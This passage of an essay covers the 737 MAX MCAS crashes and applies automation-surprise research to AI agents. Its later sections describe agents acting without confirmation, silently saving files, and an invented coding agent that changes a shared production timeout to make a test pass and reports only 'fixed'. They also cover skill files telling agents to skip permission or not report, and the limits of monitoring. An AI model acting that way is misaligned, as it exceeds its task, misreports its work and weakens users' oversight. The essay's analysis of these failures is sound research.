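The Lion Air crew received no alert that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Boeing had intended the alert to be standard, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display. Lion Air was not among the roughly 20% of airlines that had bought the display. The alert might have helped the crew connect the symptoms, but it would not have identified MCAS, and its checklist gave the crew no action to take, so restoring it would have improved data availability more than observability.

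### Could the crews have recovered?

The earlier Lion Air flight is the best evidence that they could. Its captain noticed that the stabiliser kept moving after the first officer stopped trimming, and used two cutout switches to turn off the trim motor. When he switched the motor back on, the nose-down movement returned almost immediately, so he turned it off again. The crew, who did not know about MCAS, adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight and landed in Jakarta.

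Even this crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognize the problem, with help from a third pilot travelling in the cockpit, who warned the captain that the aircraft was diving. After landing, the captain did not report the stick shaker or his use of the cutout switches, so the next crew did not have the most useful information about the fault.

On the accident flight, the captain kept control for some time by repeatedly trimming the nose up. He then handed the aircraft to the first officer without mentioning how much correction it needed. The first officer made smaller corrections, and the stabiliser moved further out of position. By the end, the first officer was pulling with a force of 103 pounds, above the 75 pounds that certification rules allow for a short time. KNKT could not determine why the captain said nothing, but he may not have realised how much he was trimming. Handovers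 between people can fail in the way Norman described for autopilots.

According to KNKT, the crew could have recovered by using the cutout switches, trimming long enough to undo each movement completely, or no longer using electric trim, so that MCAS did not reset. The last option would have made little sense to pilots who did not know how MCAS worked.

Boeing's analysis had relied on crews responding within about three seconds. The accident captain pulled back on the column in less than two seconds, but he did not use electric trim until MCAS had been moving the stabiliser for ten seconds. In the earlier inequality, *d* was short because he noticed the aircraft's movement quickly, but *r* was long because he took far longer to respond effectively.

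The Ethiopian crew had more information. The NTSB noted that Boeing had described MCAS to all 737 MAX operators four months before the crash, and called the Ethiopian investigators' criticism of the documentation misleading. It also found that an object, most likely a bird, had broken off the sensor's vane. According to Flightradar24, the Ethiopian final report named only the activation of MCAS as the probable cause, and French and US investigators took the unusual step of publishing their own comments. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* describes the US objections as a response to a report that blamed Boeing but not the airline or its pilots.

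But knowing about MCAS did not make it easy to counter. According to Ethiopia's preliminary report of April 2019, the crew used the cutout switches and then could not move the trim by hand. The engines were still near takeoff power, and the trim wheel is harder to turn at high speed. The flight recorder later registered brief electric trim inputs, so the motor had power again, and another automatic nose-down movement followed about five seconds later. Better speed control might have saved the aircraft, but the cutout switches had the weakness of any all-or-nothing control, because they removed the pilots' electric trim along with MCAS.

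### "Wrong, strong and silent"

Dekker and Woods (2024) drew on the crashes in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent*, a commentary in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. They added "wrong" to the older phrase "strong and silent" to describe automation that acts with high authority on bad input. They also called such systems "literal-minded", meaning that they follow their rules correctly for the situation their inputs describe but cannot detect when that differs from the real situation. MCAS did what its software required for an aircraft close to a stall, and could not detect that the aircraft was not close to one. Dekker and Woods also pointed to hidden connections in control software, through which one failure can have several apparently unrelated effects.

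Others see the crashes as a more familiar engineering failure. Jeffrey Guzzetti, a former head of the FAA's accident investigation division, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) that the Indonesian report confirmed that Boeing had failed to ensure a safe design and that the FAA's oversight was inadequate. On this view, we don't need a new theory of automation to explain why a powerful flight-control function should not depend on one sensor. Comparing the two sensors would probably have prevented both crashes, whatever the pilots knew.

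KNKT's account of the certification process connects the two explanations. Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", because it expected pilots to counter it. With that rating, Boeing did not have to use two sensors or do the more detailed failure analyses. In the simulator, Boeing tested a movement of 0.6 degrees but never the full 2.5. Its engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one because they assumed the crew would correct each one. The decision to accept one sensor therefore rested partly on a mistaken assumption about how people and automation would work together.

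"Silent" is the least exact part of the description, because the trim wheel moved, the control column shook and several warnings appeared in the cockpit. The word fits only in Woods and Sarter's sense of weak feedback. Experimental researchers have also objected that this vocabulary makes accident stories vivid but offers little that they can test.

The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020. Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both sensors, act only once for each high reading, and let pilots overcome it with the column alone. It had also made the disagreement alert work on every aircraft, and pilots now had to train for MCAS faults in a simulator. The alert and the training gave crews a better chance of understanding a fault, but the most direct protection came from making MCAS less likely to act on bad data and limiting its effect if it did.

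## Applying the critique to AI agents, 2025 to 2026

Woods and Sarter applied their argument to "machine agents" in general, not only to aircraft, and in the title of their 2000 study they called the A320's automation "a powerful and independent agent". Today "agent" usually means an AI system that uses a language model to plan and take actions with software tools over many steps. Such an agent might edit a program, search a folder or send an email, often while its user is doing something else.

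### What Woods and his colleagues have said about AI

Woods (2025) applied his critique to AI agents in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, slides for a December 2025 seminar in Norway. He predicted that software agents "will misbehave as people delegate more authority to more capable machines", and that greater capability would make the consequences larger. He linked this to his and Dekker's argument about automation that is both strong and wrong.

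The slides contain little evidence about AI agents. Most of their detailed findings come from a study in which Mike Rayo, Woods's colleague at Ohio State, and others re-analyzed 18 aviation incidents and accidents. In these cases, automated systems sometimes overruled crews who were trying to fix a problem, and sometimes hid the faults of other automated systems. Woods is extrapolating when he expects the same from AI agents.

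Woods has also run an experiment on people working with AI, although the AI only made predictions and could not act. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) asked 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses to review ten past intensive-care cases each and rate how concerned they were about each patient. Participants always saw the patient's vital signs and test results. In some conditions they also saw an AI estimate of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, AI annotations pointing out relevant data, or both.

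Participants performed 53 to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, but 96 to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A drop of more than 100% is presumably possible because participants did well by showing more concern for emergencies than for other cases, and a bad enough prediction could lead them to reverse that ranking. Some of the misleading predictions were about cases that nurses without AI had found easy.

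The annotations made little difference. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), performance collapsed even when the accompanying data did not support the prediction. Rayo thought that the prediction, displayed as a solid red bar, had overwhelmed everything else on the screen. This result casts doubt on the idea that explanations alone can make AI observable. But the annotations might have had more influence beside a less prominent prediction, which the experiment did not test.

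*Configuration Work* (2025), a study of language models in everyday work, also draws on the aviation research, comparing the models' unpredictability to automation surprises.

### The three properties in an AI agent

Woods's slides directly apply only "strong" to AI agents. Extending "silent" and "difficult to direct" to them is an inference, though other research on agents supports parts of it.

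An agent's strength depends on its tools, its permissions and how long it works unattended. An agent that can run any command, for example, can do almost anything the user's account allows. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes how users of more autonomous agents have fewer chances to intervene before an action takes effect. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (2025), Cihon, Stein and colleagues inspected the code of ten applications built with AutoGen, a software framework for agents, and scored seven as never consulting the user. The sample was small and is now old, and code inspection cannot show how people used the applications.

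This strength is partly the developer's choice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) points out that a developer can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every action.

An agent is silent when it acts without announcing the action, or when its final report leaves the action out. Cihon and colleagues warn that logs may help developers find faults without giving users "meaningful observability". Woods and Sarter draw a similar distinction between available data and observability. The distinction between logs and meaningful observability was hard to apply, since the three people scoring the applications often disagreed about which ones gave users more than a log.

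"Difficult to direct" fits AI agents less well, because many accept corrections in ordinary language, which no flight management computer of the 1990s did. But if users can only approve an action or stop the agent, they face much the same all-or-nothing choice that Woods and Sarter criticized in cockpits. Feng and colleagues describe a middle level of autonomy at which users can pause an agent and request changes but may be unable to take over its work directly. Pilots, by contrast, could usually take over but struggled to redirect the automation while it kept working.

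### An invented example: the changed timeout

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The test fails because a payment service takes longer to reply than the five seconds the program allows. The agent finds this limit in a configuration file that the company's live website also uses. It raises the limit to 60 seconds and runs the test again. The test passes, and the agent reports that it has fixed the problem.

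The change causes no problems until the payment service stops responding one afternoon. The number of requests waiting is the arrival rate multiplied by how long each one waits. If 20 customers a second try to pay, the old 5-second limit would have left 20 × 5 = 100 requests waiting, but the new 60-second limit leaves 20 × 60 = 1,200. A server with room for 500 would have survived under the old limit, but now it fails.

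The agent's log is complete, and one of its 150 entries for files opened, commands run and lines edited records the timeout's change from 5 to 60. Anyone who already suspects the timeout can find that entry in seconds, but the developer has no reason to suspect it because the test passes. Similarly, the pilots at Atlanta had the correct mode label in front of them but no reason to read it. As in the Bangalore crash, a narrow instruction also had a wider effect than anyone intended.

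A display that met Woods and Sarter's three criteria would make this entry stand out from the other 149. It would need to use the log, because the agent reported only that the problem was fixed. It would show the transition by placing the old and new values side by side. Before the edit, it would show that the agent was about to change a file used by the live website. It could also mark every edited file on a map of the project, making a change far from the test easy to spot. The developer would then need a way to correct the agent without discarding its work, perhaps by telling it to keep the diagnosis but leave shared settings alone.

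The hardest part is working out what else depends on the file. In his slides, Woods uses a much larger example of hidden dependencies, the Amazon Web Services outage of 20 October 2025, to show how one breakdown can disable many apparently unrelated services.

### Students using a general-purpose agent

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, studied how 20 computer science undergraduates responded to an agent that acted for them. All had used ChatGPT, but most had little experience delegating to agents. Each spent 25 to 30 minutes using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands, write files and send messages. They worked through five tasks in the same order, using made-up documents and a test email account, and rated the agent from 1 to 5 after each task.

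In the second task, students had the agent write and send an email to a professor, and it sent the email without showing a draft. Students rated their trust in the agent at 3.10 on average for this task, compared with 3.80 to 3.95 for the others. They rated their wish for the agent to ask before acting at 4.65, compared with 2.40 to 2.85. All 20 students named the lack of confirmation as a concern, even though most thought the email was adequate or good.

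Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret" and distinguish it from the automation surprise that Sarter and Woods described. In an automation surprise, they write, the user is confused about what the system did or why, whereas in delegation regret the user understands the action and accepts that the agent did it competently, but wishes it had asked first.

The email task is an odd basis for saying that the agent exceeded its authority, because the students had been told to have it send the email. One student acknowledged this but still thought the agent should have waited for someone to review the draft. The students may have been objecting less to an unauthorized action than to losing their last chance to correct the email, which is a complaint about directability.

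The fourth task is closer to "silent" automation. The agent produced a two-day schedule and also saved it as a file without telling the students, and 8 of the 20 expressed surprise. The file did no harm, and Pochampally and colleagues attributed the discomfort to the agent's failure to disclose it. They classed the reaction as delegation regret, but by their own definitions it looks at least as much like an automation surprise.

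The fixed order of tasks makes it hard to separate the effect of sending an email from the effects of practice and novelty. The main result also depends on a version of OpenClaw that sent emails without a preview. The study shows what this group disliked about that design, but it did not test whether a preview would have helped them catch mistakes. Pochampally and colleagues recommend previews for actions that users cannot undo, along with a running log of the files the agent touches. They warn that previews slow the agent down, that users may ignore a log with too much detail, and that users given too many permission settings may allow everything.

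### Instructions that tell agents not to ask

An agent's users may not know who gave it permission to act. Many agents load "skills", reusable instruction files for particular tasks, which people copy from one another. Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, searched 1.53 million English-language skills from public software repositories for instructions that reduce human control. They used a list of phrases to find candidate passages, classified 2,097 by hand with help from a language model, and trained a classifier to label the rest.

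About one skill in seventeen, or roughly 88,000, contained at least one instruction that reduced human control. A larger share, 16.9%, contained an instruction that increased it. But in the hand-classified sample, 70.1% of the instructions that reduced control applied unconditionally, without a restriction such as "only in automated tests".

Most of the passages gave the agent more freedom to act, by answering permission prompts in advance, skipping confirmation or telling it to keep working. Only 4.5% told the agent to act without reporting, for example by not announcing each saved change to the code. But this kind was the most common among the most widely copied passages, at 22.6%.

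Skills make it harder to tell who granted the authority. In the cockpit, either the operator or the designer granted it. A skill's author is often neither the agent's designer nor its user, and a user who installs a skill without reading it may not know that it removed a check, just as the Lion Air pilots did not know about MCAS.

Many of these instructions are harmless conveniences, such as accepting the default answer when installing a software package. Sanko and Tian studied only the text of the files, not whether agents obeyed the instructions or whether anything went wrong as a result. Their count is probably too low, since they estimated that their phrase list found only about a third of the relevant instructions, though that estimate has a wide margin of error.

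### Where the cockpit comparison breaks down

The designers of a flight management system could list all its modes, and an airline could teach them to its pilots. A general-purpose agent can combine tools in ways that neither its developer nor its user anticipated, so its designer cannot label every behaviour. Its permission settings work somewhat like modes, since the same request may produce a draft under one setting and a sent email under another, but they cover only a small part of what it may do.

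Agents also report on their work in prose, which can leave things out. The mode label that the pilots at Atlanta missed was correct, whereas OpenClaw's reply to the students did not mention the file it had saved. A written summary can still help users understand the work if they can check it against a record of the agent's actions.

The users are different too. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, point out that researchers established the classic effects of automation, such as worse human performance when it fails, only with trained operators in limited domains. They write that it is an open question whether these effects are stronger, weaker or different among untrained users of generative AI. Woods and Sarter's explanation gives some reason to expect more surprises among these users, because gaps in the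 operator's understanding were one of its three converging factors. The student study could not test this prediction because it was too small and had no trained group.

Time may be the largest difference. Pilots sometimes had seconds to respond, while a developer may have days to review a code change before it reaches customers, which makes *T* much longer in the earlier inequality, *d* + *r* < *T*. The extra time helps only if someone notices the problem before it runs out, and in the timeout example nobody does. Once an agent sends an email that cannot be recalled, however, *T* is effectively zero, and even perfect feedback comes too late. The user has to see the email before the agent sends it, which is what the students wanted.

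### Can people keep up?

A more serious objection is that people cannot supervise fast or numerous agents, however good the display. If 20 agents each take 300 actions an hour and a person needs ten seconds to check each action, that person can check only 360 of the 6,000 actions, or 6%.

The nurse experiment suggests that speed is only part of the difficulty. Participants considered one patient at a time, yet Morey and colleagues concluded that they did not reliably recognize when the AI was wrong. Supervision may also be tiring. *AI Automates Scut Work But Requires Increased Human Supervision* (Hendrick, 2026) cites a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 US workers in which 14% of those using AI at work reported mental fatigue from using or overseeing it too much. The survey's definition covered both, so the figure does not show how much of the fatigue came from supervising.

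One reply is that observability only ever required people to notice abnormal patterns, not to check every action. For software agents, Woods proposes "What's Next" diagrams, which would show what a group of agents is about to do in light of other events. He says only custom-made examples exist so far, and there are no tools for building them at scale.

Developers can also reserve human approval for the actions that matter most. The students were content to let the agent search files and plan a schedule with little supervision. The email was the only action they strongly wanted to approve. If 1% of the 6,000 actions needed approval, one person would have 60 decisions to make an hour, with a minute for each. This works only if developers choose the right actions. A rule that covered emails and payments but not configuration files would have let the timeout change through without approval.

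Another reply is to have AI do most of the monitoring and alert a person when something looks wrong. This directly addresses the shortage of human attention, but Woods warns that when automation monitors other automation, the people overseeing it need new kinds of observability. In the aviation cases, automatic safeguards sometimes missed a fault or raised a false alarm, and either error could mislead the crew.

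Automated monitors can also miss problems that nobody asked them to look for. When Sanko and Tian tested two security scanners for skills, the better one found 46% of the instructions that reduced human control. It also flagged most of the skills whose sampled passage did not reduce control, so its warnings did little to distinguish the two groups. When the researchers asked the scanners' own language model specifically about human oversight, it found 61%, with far fewer false alarms.

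None of these replies shows that one person can safely supervise 20 agents. To find out, Morey and colleagues propose testing people and AI together on cases where the AI does well, does poorly and fails, and reporting each kind separately because an average could hide a rare but disastrous failure. They acknowledge that this takes more time, money and expertise than testing the AI alone.
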